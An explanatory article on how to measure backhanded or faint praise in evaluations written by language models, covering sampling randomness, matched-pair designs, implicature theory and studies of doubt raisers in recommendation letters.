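# Backhanded praise in evaluations written by language models, and how to measure it

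## Evaluations written by language models, and how their wording is compared

A model-written evaluation is a text in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assesses a person or their work, with or without a score. Teachers, recruiters and care workers now use these evaluations, and researchers have begun to ask whether models describe members of different groups in different words when the work is the same. The differences can be as slight as calling one group's essays "excellent" and another group's "commendable", a compliment that can suggest the writer did well only by a low standard.

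Suppose a teacher pastes the same essay into a model twice. The first time, the prompt (the text that the user gives the model) includes the sentence "The student is male". The second time it includes "The student is female". Two evaluations come back, both fictional:

> An excellent essay. The argument is clear and the examples support it. 16 out of 20.

> A commendable essay. The argument is clear and the examples support it. 16 out of 20.

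Someone who sees the two side by side will probably conclude that the model expected less of the girl, and that the word "female" is the reason. The first half of that may be a fair reading of the words. The second half doesn't follow, because the teacher could have written "male" both times and got exactly the same two replies. (In ordinary use nobody sees the two side by side anyway. Each student gets one evaluation and has nothing to hold it against.)

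### Why one prompt gives many texts

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, defines a large language model as a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an evaluation, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model computes again with that token added to the text. In an invented example, after "The essay is", the model might give "strong" a probability of 60 percent, "commendable" 30 percent and "excellent" 10 percent. Because the following words depend on the word drawn, one early draw can change the rest of the paragraph.

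A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest word when it picks the next one at random. The usual formula raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the likeliest word's probability approaches 100%.

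At commonly used temperatures, a model given the same prompt again nearly always writes a different text. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran the same prompts twenty or thirty times each on two small models. At a temperature of 0.7, about 99 percent of the replies were distinct, and any two replies to the same prompt shared only about half their vocabulary. Length also varies. In *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, three runs of one prompt produced 442, 409 and 368 words.

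Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully stop a model from giving different replies to the same prompt. In Nicholson's experiment, the number of distinct replies at temperature 0 was 24 percent of the number of runs for one model, or about seven different texts in thirty runs, and 9 percent for the other. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the best explanation. It describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.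 When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Even if a model were perfectly repeatable at temperature 0, its output could hide differences in word choice. Suppose the label "female" raises the probability of "commendable" from 30 to 45 percent and lowers that of "strong" from 60 to 50 percent. At temperature 0, the model writes "strong" with or without the label, so the output doesn't reveal the shift. Teachers who use the model at an ordinary temperature would still get "commendable" more often and "strong" less often for students labeled "female."

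The teacher's pair proves little, as the same invented numbers show. Suppose the model uses "commendable" in 30 percent of its evaluations of this essay, whatever the prompt says about the student. The chance that the word appears in the girl's evaluation but not in the boy's is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. So about one in five teachers who tried this would get a suspicious-looking pair from a model that treats the two labels identically, and another one in five would get the reverse. Over 600 essays, one would expect about 126 pairs of each kind, and only a clear imbalance between the two counts would suggest that the label affects the wording.

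### The score and the words around it

Many evaluations consist of a number and some prose, and the two can disagree. Alexander had seven current models grade data science projects against a 26-item rubric, giving a score and a comment for each item. The scores vary between runs, much as the prose does. When the same model graded the same final submission three times, the three totals matched in only 12 percent of cases, and they differed by almost 4 percentage points on average.

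Scores are easy to compare. The two fictional students both got 16 out of 20, so an auditor who looked only at the marks would report equal treatment. Any inequality is in the words "excellent" and "commendable", and the auditor has to examine the prose to find it.

Repeated runs are also more useful for studying an evaluation's wording than for finding the right mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports that averaging several gradings makes the score more stable but not more accurate. Two models in the audit that tracked human marks equally well still disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature 0, gave only about 10 percent of essays the same mark across repeated runs. Its rankings of the essays agreed well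 from run to run (a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the human ranking (about 0.1). Repetition therefore reveals the model's habits but little about the essay's merit, which suits a study of wording because those habits are what it examines.

### Where people use model-written evaluations

Teachers in British schools currently use AI much more to write about pupils than to mark their work, so a check on marks alone would miss most of this use. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology show. Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that, among those who used AI, 39 percent used it for pupil reports, 13 percent for contributions to documents on special educational needs, and 8 percent for marking or grading. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*,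 also gives a figure of 39 percent for school reports in autumn 2025, from the polling service Teacher Tapp. The gap between reports and marking may be narrowing. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, only 7 percent of teachers in English state schools used AI for marking, but the share among secondary teachers had risen from 6 to 10 percent in a year.

In the United States, the more visible product is the AI writing coach, which comments on student drafts. Sparks (2026) reported in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that these coaches have become popular because they give quick feedback on hundreds of drafts. The SCALE Initiative's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool* examined about 87,000 of the heaviest users of one large platform for teachers and found that those in middle and high schools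 used it mainly for teaching materials, feedback and assessment. In 2026, 58 percent of US teachers told Gallup that they receive no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

Hiring has the highest headline figure for AI use, but it may be the least informative. O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, takes the figure from a survey by Resume Genius, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and it covers any use of AI in any part of recruitment. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* lists uses separately. Screening or ranking applications, which is closer to scoring than to writing an evaluation, came to 35 percent. Another 21 percent used AI around interviews to write questions, take notes or summarize information about candidates. Some of that output is prose about a person that a manager may read before deciding.

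According to *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), care services in the US and UK use language models to turn recordings of visits into notes and to summarize long case files. These summaries usually have no score, so a care manager who has no time to read the full file can judge how ill or capable someone is only from the model's words.

The evidence on reference letters is thin and older. Whittaker, in *ChatGPT*, reported that teachers were using AI to write references for UCAS, the British university admissions service, when only a third of teachers used AI at all. The practice therefore exists, but how common it is now is unknown.

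### Matched pairs and plain comparisons

A *lexical asymmetry* is a difference in how often a word or kind of word appears in texts about two groups. A *group signal* is a stated label, name, pronoun or way of writing that indicates to the model which group a person belongs to. A *matched pair* is two model outputs whose inputs differ only in the group signal.

The simplest way to look for a lexical asymmetry is to collect the evaluations that a model has written about real people, sort them by group and count how often each word appears. A serious weakness of this comparison is that it can show an asymmetry that the group signal didn't cause, because the groups' work may differ in quality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model uses "commendable" for 10 percent of very good essays and 40 percent of middling ones, regardless of who wrote them. In one school, 70 percent of the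 boys' essays are very good and 30 percent are middling, while the girls' proportions are reversed. The word will then appear in 19 percent of the boys' evaluations and 31 percent of the girls', entirely because of the difference in essay quality.

Comparing only essays with the same score may not fix this if the model also assigned the scores, because the group label may have affected them. A girl whose essay lost two points because of the label would then be matched with a boy whose essay was weaker. Independent human marks are a better basis for matching, but two essays with the same mark can still have different strengths, and a fair evaluator would describe them differently.

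A matched comparison keeps the evaluated work the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models write feedback on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students under several descriptions of the student. The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher. The researchers either added one sentence describing the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White", or left the prompt unchanged. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0 and studied the feedback, not the scores. Since each description went with the same essays, differences in essay quality could not account for the shifts in wording they found.

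Matching takes more work when the signal appears throughout a document. Rickman started with real records of older people in London, in which "Mrs", "she" and "lady" may occur in any sentence, and had a language model rewrite each record with the gender changed, so that "an older lady" with dementia became "an older gentleman". Rickman excluded records that mentioned, for example, a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the gender would not produce a comparable situation. Rickman also excluded every pair in which the two versions differed in their number of sentences or, gendered words aside, in the number of words per sentence. That left 617 pairs for the models to summarize.

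Some signals can't be swapped so cleanly. If a student's dialect reveals where she comes from, changing the dialect also changes the essay, so the two outputs are no longer about the same work. Plain comparisons still have some value here because they at least cover the signals that reach a model in real use, though it is often unclear what those are. Phalen told Sparks that researchers don't know what information about students AI tools can access once a school connects them to its other systems.

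In the matched design, changing the label also changes the prompt, and almost any change to a prompt affects the output. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms or made other minor changes of wording, the share of distinct replies from one model at temperature 0 rose from 24 to 57 percent. Some difference between two evaluations is therefore expected when the label changes, even with all randomness switched off. A consistent difference would be surprising, such as "commendable" appearing in the girl's evaluation in essay after essay. To gauge the ordinary variation, a researcher can run every essay twice with "male" in the prompt and count how often "commendable" appears in only one of the two replies, then do the same with "male" and "female" and compare the counts.

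## How a compliment can lower the person it praises

If a model calls girls' essays "commendable" more often than boys' essays, the difference matters only if it leads readers to think less of the girls. The word itself is favourable, so any harm must come from what readers infer. They may notice that the writer could have used a stronger word or didn't mention a particular quality, or they may suspect that the writer is applying a low standard.

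### Faint praise and its neighbours

*Faint praise* is praise so slight that the reader infers a criticism. "The essay is neatly laid out" is faint praise if it is the only comment on ten pages of argument. A *backhanded compliment* also implies a criticism, but its praise can be very strong. One example in the Harvard Gazette's *Let me compliment you, sort of* (2018) is "He gave an excellent presentation, for an intern." "Excellent" is strong praise, but "for an intern" sets a low standard of comparison.

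A *hedge* is a word that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "might" or "somewhat". Hedges weaken criticism as well as praise: "the argument is perhaps wrong" is gentler than "the argument is wrong". *Softening* means replacing a direct statement with a milder or vaguer one, as when a teacher who thinks the argument is wrong writes that it "could be developed further". Softening is harder to spot than a hedge, because a reader who has only the mild sentence can't tell whether it replaced a harsher one. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the example of someone saying that a man who has broken up all the furniture was a little intoxicated. Listeners who saw the furniture will recognize the understatement, but others will probably take the remark literally.

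People often leave out criticism to be polite, and this needn't lower the person they describe. Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) describe a strong social pressure against negative remarks about other people, and note that speakers use positive words more than negative ones in every language researchers have sampled. Much praise is therefore routine, and "lovely essay, thank you" tells the recipient almost nothing. Praise can still lower someone because listeners know about this habit. *Talking Up and Talking Down* (Fiske, Bergsieker and colleagues, 2015) describes how polite speakers leave out the negative and listeners infer it.

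Someone who offers faint praise usually believes what they say, while a sarcastic speaker doesn't. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know what happened, so they can see that he believes the opposite.

Openly patronising language makes the low expectation obvious, as in the invented comment "What a clever girl, using all those long words!" People disagree about what counts as talking down, so the line between patronising and ordinary praise is unclear. Siy and Cheryan (2016) point out that norms against voicing negative stereotypes have grown stronger over the decades but still largely don't apply to positive ones, which many people see as appreciation. For example, a teacher who writes that girls are always so neat may think she is being kind.

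### What the writer leaves out

Grice explains such inferences by first assuming that people in a conversation are cooperating. Each expects the other to give as much information as the purpose requires, to be truthful, to stay relevant and to be clear. When someone appears to fall short, the listener looks for an explanation that would make the remark cooperative.

His best-known example is a teacher's reference letter for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher praises the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials, and says nothing else. Both remarks are favourable and presumably true, yet the employer will conclude that the pupil is a poor philosopher. The employer can reason that the teacher isn't refusing to help, since he took the trouble to write. He taught the pupil, so he must know how good the pupil is at philosophy, and he knows that the employer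 wants to hear about it. He must therefore be holding back something he would rather not put in writing, which makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the teacher knows how good the pupil is at philosophy. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is also less than the first person needs, but the natural conclusion is that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, if someone who had barely met the pupil wrote a thin reference, the employer would learn nothing about his philosophy. But when a language model has just received a whole essay, ignorance doesn't explain what its feedback leaves out, so a student who gets back three kind sentences about her spelling may well decide that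 her argument was weak.

Readers can apply the same reasoning to a single adjective. Ronai and Xiang (2022) spell out the steps for a film. A speaker who calls the film good could have been more informative by calling it excellent. Since she didn't, her listener concludes that she believes it isn't excellent. Linguists call this a scalar implicature because the words form a scale on which the stronger one includes the weaker, so an excellent film is also a good one.

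Many people don't draw the conclusion. When van Tiel and colleagues tested 43 such pairs of words in 2016, almost 90 percent of participants inferred "not all" from "some", but fewer than 40 percent inferred "not excellent" from "good". Beltrama and Xiang, in *Is good better than excellent?*, tested scales of three adjectives, such as "decent", "good" and "excellent". People inferred that nothing better applied when they read the adjective at the bottom of a scale, but not when they read the one in the middle, such as "good".

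"Commendable" probably isn't faint praise merely because "excellent" is stronger. Most readers would probably have to consider it close to "decent" before they heard a criticism in it, and it isn't clear that they do. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think they could. It shows that people can use positive moral words for acts that are welcome but no better than expected, though negative moral words don't deflate in this way. "Commendable" has moral overtones, since people often use it of someone who has done the right thing, so "a commendable essay" could mean one that did what the assignment asked. But the paper studied remarks about character and conduct, and extending its result to schoolwork is a guess.

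### Nice, therefore not clever

Praising a person for one quality can make listeners think less of them on another. Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012), in *The innuendo effect*, start from the view that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out what they intend). The halo effect would lead a listener who hears that someone is warm to assume they are competent too. Kervyn and colleagues predicted that the opposite would happen when a speaker conspicuously leaves out one of the two.

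In the first experiment, 139 students imagined being in a group of three that needed a fourth member, either for a trip or for a major class assignment. In the scenario, the student had missed a meeting with a candidate called Pat and asked the other two members what Pat was like. After a pause, they gave one of three answers: Pat had made a very positive overall impression, Pat seemed very nice, sociable and outgoing, or Pat seemed very smart, hard-working and competent. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how warm and how competent they thought the other two had found Pat.

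| What the speakers said about Pat | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive overall impression | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| Nice, sociable and outgoing | 5.59 | 4.18 |
| Smart, hard-working and competent | 3.84 | 5.78 |

Compared with the general remark, praise for warmth alone lowered Pat's competence rating by 0.84 points, and praise for competence alone lowered Pat's warmth rating by 1.14 points. One-sided praise also made Pat less welcome. For the class assignment, students rated Pat's suitability at 3.96 when Pat was described as "nice", against 5.26 when Pat was said to have made a good overall impression. The praised quality also stopped helping Pat. After the general remark, students who rated Pat higher on the quality that mattered less for the task also considered Pat a better choice (a correlation of 0.47). After praise for that quality alone, the correlation was about zero.

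The pause in each answer, and the word "Well" at the start, may have led the students to expect something bad. But the pause alone doesn't explain the lower ratings. Kervyn and colleagues point out that all the students read it, including those who heard the general remark, and that ratings fell only on the quality the speakers had left out. The pause may still have made students more alert to the omission, and a written evaluation has no pause.

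A second experiment, with 102 students, replaced Pat with either Ryan or Molly. It kept only the general remark and the praise for an irrelevant quality, such as calling someone nice when the group needed help with an assignment. Ratings on the relevant quality fell from 5.32 with the general remark to 4.24 with the irrelevant praise, and the fall was not reliably larger for Molly than for Ryan. The students also described Ryan or Molly in their own words, and Kervyn and colleagues showed those descriptions to 161 American adults. For the class assignment, the descriptions conveyed the innuendo about Molly but not the one about Ryan. The adults rated Molly's competence at 5.40 if the students had heard the general remark and 3.78 if the students had heard only that she was nice, compared with 4.57 and 4.74 for Ryan.

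The result is suggestive for a study of unequal wording, but fragile. Part of the contrast comes from Ryan's low starting point, since the adults thought him less competent than Molly when the students had heard only the general remark. The 81 adults who did these four sets of ratings were also reading descriptions by only 52 students, 10 to 15 per condition, so a few unusually harsh accounts of Molly could have moved the average a long way.

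### Good, for one of them

The psychologist Monica Biernat and her colleagues developed the theory of *shifting standards* in the early 1990s. According to this theory, people who judge a member of a group in words such as "good" or "tall" tend to compare that person with the rest of the group. They call a woman of five feet nine tall but not a man of the same height, because "tall" tacitly means "tall for a woman" or "tall for a man". Biernat and her colleagues asked people to judge the heights of men and women in photographs. The gap between the sexes was larger when people answered in feet and inches, which are the same for everybody, than when they answered on a scale from short to tall, which they could adjust to each group.

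Suppose a teacher expects boys' essays to earn about 14 out of 20 and girls' essays about 11, and calls an essay "good" when it is two marks better than she expects. A boy's "good" essay is then worth 16 and a girl's is worth 13. Someone who counted words would find that she treats the two groups alike. But a reader who knows or suspects that her standards differ will discount the word when it describes a girl's work, so the same compliment is worth less to the girl.

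If this teacher gets the same 16-mark essay from the boy and the girl, the boy's is two marks better than she expected and the girl's is five marks better, so the theory predicts that the girl will get the warmer word. Shifting standards therefore can't by themselves explain why the boy's essay would be called "excellent" and the girl's only "commendable", and a reader who sees "commendable" can't simply conclude that the evaluator held her to a lower standard. Extra-warm praise for a group may instead be a sign of low expectations.

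Readers' expectations about a person also affect what they infer from praise. Aparicio and Ronai (2025) compared sentences such as "The employee is smart" and "The scientist is smart", and measured how readily people inferred "not brilliant". People made this inference less readily when they considered someone in that occupation more likely to be brilliant. By the same logic, "smart" might do more harm to someone from a group that readers don't expect to be brilliant, even if an evaluator used the word equally often for everyone. This is an extrapolation from occupation to traits such as gender and race, which may work differently.

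A comparison meant to be fair to one group can still favour the other. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which makes boys the standard for girls to reach. Some people are more inclined to believe that boys have more natural skill after reading this sentence than after reading it with the groups swapped. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, those who were better at picking up such implications were more likely to show the effect. Holmes and colleagues take this as evidence that readers are responding sensibly to what the grammar suggests, and not just being careless.

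### What experiments on backhanded compliments found

A backhanded compliment states the standard by which the person is being judged. Alison Wood Brooks, a Harvard researcher who studies conversation, told the Harvard Gazette that anyone giving a compliment probably has some comparison in mind, but the recipient normally doesn't think about it and just feels good. When the compliment includes "for an intern", the recipient learns that she is "the best of the worst".

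*Backhanded Compliments* (2018) reports seven studies by Brooks, Ovul Sezer and Michael Norton, with 2,352 participants in total. They define a backhanded compliment as seeming praise that draws a comparison with a negative standard, which is a little narrower than the ordinary use because it requires a comparison. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Sezer worked, they began by asking 156 adults whether they could remember receiving one. About 85 percent could, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary compliment. The researchers sorted backhanded compliments by whether they compared the recipient with the recipient's own past, someone's expectations, another group or a stereotype. People found every type more offensive than a plain compliment, and found comparisons with a stereotype the most offensive. Norton's explanation is that a person who hears "good, for a woman"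 learns that the speaker thinks little of women and sees her mainly as one of them.

The researchers also studied why people give backhanded compliments. In one experiment, they told some participants to make themselves liked, some to convey their status and some to do both, then had them choose between giving a plain compliment and a backhanded one. Those with both aims were more likely to choose the backhanded compliment. In another experiment, participants who imagined competing with a co-worker for a promotion also tended to choose it. But neither recipients nor observers liked or respected the giver more for it. *Impression Mismanagement*, by Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides, attributes this to listeners seeing the remark as a calculated put-down.

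The compliments did discourage recipients, who ranked themselves lower against others, thought less of their own abilities and felt less motivated. This is the most relevant finding for feedback on essays, along with UNC Kenan-Flagler's report that recipients felt insulted by the praise even when they knew the giver meant it sincerely. A student may know that a language model isn't competing for a promotion, but may still feel insulted if the insult doesn't depend on malice. However, Sezer and her colleagues studied compliments between people, and students may shrug off a machine's remarks more easily.

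### "Commendable" in four sentences

Whether "commendable" lowers anyone depends mostly on the words around it. These four sentences are invented:

> She tests each claim with commendable rigour.

> This is a commendable effort.

> The essay is commendable, given her background.

> The research is commendable, but the argument fails.

"Commendable rigour" is ordinary praise for an academic essay. Rigour is a quality of the finished work, it is hard to achieve, and it matters in almost any essay of this kind. The phrase makes no comparison, and no later clause takes the compliment back. But if a critic's only comment on a love poem were that it showed commendable rigour, most readers would suspect that the poem was dull.

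"A commendable effort" is faint praise because of its noun. People can try hard and fail, so a reader who sees praise for the effort will wonder about the result, much as the employer wondered about the pupil's philosophy. Changing the adjective wouldn't help, because "an excellent effort" raises the same question. The phrase would be perfectly sincere in a school report with a separate box for effort, because there the teacher has answered the question on the form and left nothing out.

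"Commendable, given her background" is backhanded because it compares the essay with what people of her background usually write, and implies that their work usually isn't very good. Replacing "commendable" with "excellent" would hardly help. "Commendable, given that she began learning English in March" also applies a lower standard, but it can be fairer because it relies on a specific fact about the student rather than a belief about her group. It may be the right comment from a teacher assessing progress.

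"Commendable, but the argument fails" isn't backhanded, because it contains an open criticism that the student can dispute or act on. The praise may be there to soften the criticism, or it may fairly describe an essay with good research and a bad argument. A sentence with "but" becomes backhanded when it names the person's group before the "but" and praises the person after it. "She is only a first-year, but her research is commendable" implies that first-years' research usually isn't.

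To help locate the criticism in such a sentence, a reader can add a clause that denies it and check whether the result still makes sense. "This is a commendable essay, in fact the best in the class" makes sense, which shows that "commendable" doesn't mean "mediocre". "This is a commendable effort, and the result is superb" also makes sense. But "the essay is commendable, given her background, and I would expect no less from anyone" sounds confused, because "given her background" introduces a lower standard and the last clause denies it.

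Many people use "commendable" sincerely, so a reader who hears an insult every time will often be wrong. It is reasonable to infer a slight only when the context supports it and the writer had a stronger word available that they would have used for better work. If a school's marking scheme ran from "satisfactory" through "good" to "commendable", with nothing above it, a student who got the top word would have no grounds for complaint. A student whose evaluator calls equally good essays "excellent" has better grounds, though she will rarely know how those essays were described.

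It is harder to infer anything from the words an evaluation left out when a language model wrote it. Grice's employer assumes that the teacher chose what to write and had a reason for not writing more. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may write "commendable" even when "excellent" was the likelier word. A student would naturally read "commendable" as "not excellent", but for that one essay the inference can be wrong. Even if "commendable" appears consistently more often for girls, someone would have to read the sentences, because "commendable rigour" and "a commendable effort" are quite different kinds of praise.

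## What faint praise does to readers

The most direct evidence on whether a phrase like "a commendable effort" affects decisions comes from studies of recommendation letters. Readers of these letters are choosing among candidates and are used to looking for hints, and the letters are so favourable overall that a lukewarm sentence stands out. Unless otherwise noted, humans wrote the letters and evaluations in the studies below.

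### Doubt raisers in real letters

For *Exploring the color of glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) read 312 letters of recommendation for the successful applicants to 103 faculty posts at a large American medical school. They used the term *doubt raiser* for a phrase that makes the reader question the candidate. Their six kinds are negativity, faint praise, hedges, irrelevant information, potentially negative comments, and comments the writer leaves unexplained, such as "now that she has chosen to leave the laboratory". Later work usually credits them with only the first four. One of their examples of faint praise is "I have every confidence that Bill will become better than average."

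Trix and Psenka found at least one doubt raiser in 24 percent of the letters for women and 12 percent of the letters for men. One writer called a woman's performance "especially impressive" given the turmoil in her personal life, then described her medical history in detail. They call this "apparent commendation". It works like "commendable, given her background", but the employer also learns things the applicant would surely have kept private.

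Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, point out several weaknesses in Trix and Psenka's study. Trix and Psenka classified the phrases themselves and knew each applicant's gender, so they may have been quicker to see doubt in a woman's letter. They also treated the letters as independent, although each applicant had about three. Counting three doubtful letters about one weak applicant as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Madera and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that the earlier paper has no significance tests. It gives a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in doubt raisers, though this is probably too low because of the repeated applicants.

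Everyone in the sample got the job, so the letters can't show whether doubt raisers kept anyone from being hired. Trix and Psenka also couldn't rule out that the school had hired more of the men for research positions, which might call for a different kind of letter.

The first of Madera and colleagues' two studies fixes several of these problems. It covers 624 letters for 174 applicants, 85 women and 89 men, to eight assistant professorships in psychology at one American university. The researchers removed all signs of gender from the letters and didn't tell the three coders what the study was about. The coders counted the doubt raisers of each kind and also rated, from 1 to 9, how much each kind was present.

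| | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 14% | 10% |
| Hedge | 20% | 15% |
| Faint praise | 30% | 24% |
| Irrelevant information | 12% | 16% |
| At least one doubt raiser | 54% | 51% |
| Two or more | 13% | 7% |

Faint praise was the most common kind of doubt raiser for both sexes. The overall gap between the sexes was much smaller than in the medical school letters, and appeared mainly in letters with several doubt raisers. It may be smaller partly because the coders didn't know the applicants' gender, though the letters also came from a different field.

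To account for applicants with more than one letter, Madera and colleagues used a nested model, which separates differences among one person's letters from differences between people. Only 14 percent of the variation in doubt raisers lay between applicants. A doubt raiser therefore reflects the particular letter more than the applicant, and another referee for the same person may well have written none.

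The model also adjusted for the applicant's total publications, first-author publications, highest journal impact factor, honours, courses taught, years in graduate school, years of postdoctoral work and school ranking, as well as the post and the length of the letter. Adjusting for postdoctoral work, at least, mattered because the men averaged 1.39 years of it and the women 0.72. Letters for women still contained significantly more negativity, hedging and faint praise than letters for men, but not more irrelevant information. Male and female referees did not differ reliably.

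This is decent evidence of a small difference. It doesn't prove that equally good applicants got unequal letters, because a supervisor knows much that isn't on a CV. Madera and colleagues accept that they may have missed something of this kind, but doubt it would be large.

### What 305 professors made of them

In their second study, Madera and colleagues sent 305 professors at American universities a one-page letter about a candidate for a junior research post. The letters differed only in the candidate's gender and one sentence near the top. The professors rated the candidate's competence in research and in teaching from 1 to 7.

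| Kind of sentence | Key words | Research rating |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information | "an avid skier and enjoys photography" | 3.96 |
| Control | "a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 |
| Faint praise | "will become better than average" | 3.52 |
| Hedge | "uncertain that AA has the potential to become one of the best" | 3.43 |
| Negativity | "does not have the skills to be the best researcher" | 2.89 |

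Later accounts differ on whether faint praise lowered research ratings as negativity and hedging did. According to the paper, negativity and hedging significantly lowered the ratings, while ratings with faint praise did not differ significantly from those with the control sentence.

The figures leave more room for doubt than that summary suggests. Faint praise lowered the candidate's score by 0.26 points relative to the control. A rough calculation from the published averages, spreads and group sizes gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.2, so faint praise could be harmless or nearly as bad as open criticism. Hedging lowered the score by 0.35 points, only 0.09 more than faint praise did. By the same calculation, that 0.35-point drop is about one and a half standard errors, and even a single comparison normally needs about two to be significant.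 This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that hedging had a significant effect. Only the effect of negativity is clear from the published numbers.

The control sentence may also have made the harm look smaller. "Solid" is not strong praise in academic hiring, and Madera and colleagues list "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid" among the doubt raisers from their first study. The rest of the test letter is also lukewarm, praising the candidate's "competence" and mentioning a paper in "a solid journal". The control candidate's research rating was below the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compares faint praise with slightly less faint praise. "Better than average" might do much more harm in a glowing letter, but the study did not test one.

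The teaching ratings did not differ significantly overall, perhaps because every sentence except the one about skiing concerned research ability. Oddly, faint praise, not negativity, produced the lowest teaching rating (4.66, against 5.10 for the control), but that could easily be chance.

The professors also weren't making a hiring decision. They rated one candidate from one letter, whereas a hiring committee compares dozens of candidates and has their CVs and papers too. A quarter-point drop might affect who gets an interview only when several candidates are nearly tied.

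### Fair readers, unequal letters

The professors' reactions did not depend reliably on the candidate's gender. Those who read the negative sentence rated the man lower (2.56) than the woman (3.21), but the groups were small and the interaction between gender and type of sentence was not significant.

Madera and colleagues conclude that a doubt raiser harms a man as much as a woman, and that women lose out because their letters contain more doubt raisers. The inequality therefore arises before the committee reads the letters, and giving the committee identical letters about men and women would not reveal it. The theory of shifting standards describes a different problem, in which the same word counts for less when it describes a woman.

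The same reasoning applies to a model that calls more girls' essays than boys' essays "a commendable effort". If the phrase lowers a reader's opinion at all, girls are worse off as a group, even if every reader judges girls and boys by the same standard.

The average disadvantage for women may still be small. Negativity appeared in 14 percent of women's letters and 10 percent of men's, and in the experiment it lowered the research rating by 0.89 points. Multiplying the 4-percentage-point gap by that loss gives an average disadvantage of under 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. But that average combines most women, who lose nothing, with a few who lose almost a whole point, which could easily decide the competition.

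*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) is closer to real decisions. It analysed 6,365 letters for 2,227 new PhDs in economics and finance who had applied to a research institution in the United States, and followed the candidates' early careers. One measure was the share of "grindstone" words, Trix and Psenka's term for words such as "hardworking" and "diligent", which can suggest that someone makes up in effort for what they lack in talent. These words made up a nearly 10 percent larger share of women's letters than of men's. The share of "standout" words, such as "superb", was about the same for women and men.

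The strongest letters recommend the candidate to a "top" department. Many letters left this out, and the gap between groups was larger here. Letters for women were 18 percent less likely than letters for men to include this recommendation. Compared with letters for white candidates, letters for Black or Hispanic candidates were 30 percent less likely to include it, and letters for Asian candidates were 45 percent less likely. An employer who knows the convention will notice the omission, just as Grice's employer noticed that the teacher had not mentioned philosophy.

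Candidates with a "top" recommendation were more likely to start at one of the top 20 departments, and they published more in leading journals. Candidates whose letters had a higher share of grindstone words published less in those journals. These links held after adjustment for the candidate's field and university, but they don't show that the wording changed anyone's career. Journal editors don't normally see these letters. Either the better letters led to jobs that made it easier to publish, or the referees had correctly identified the stronger researchers, and the data can't separate these explanations.

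### Studies that found little or no difference

Several recent studies from American medicine found much less. Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, used a word-counting program to examine 431 letters for applicants to one neurology training programme in New York. Their list of doubt raisers included "average", "accepts criticism well" and "shows improvement". Their main analysis found no significant difference by gender or race in doubt raisers or any other category. In the smaller groups, the only difference was that full professors used more gendered words, such as "gentleman", in letters for men. Rana and colleagues conclude that neurology programmes can reasonably keep using such letters.

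The result is reassuring about large differences but not about small ones. Suppose the true rates of faint praise were the 30 and 24 percent that Madera and colleagues found. With 239 letters for women and 192 for men, a simple comparison of the two rates would reach ordinary significance only about three times in ten. Rana and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold because they ran 16 tests, and at that threshold the chance falls to about 6 percent. (They measured how often the words occurred, not how many letters had them, so these figures are only a guide.)

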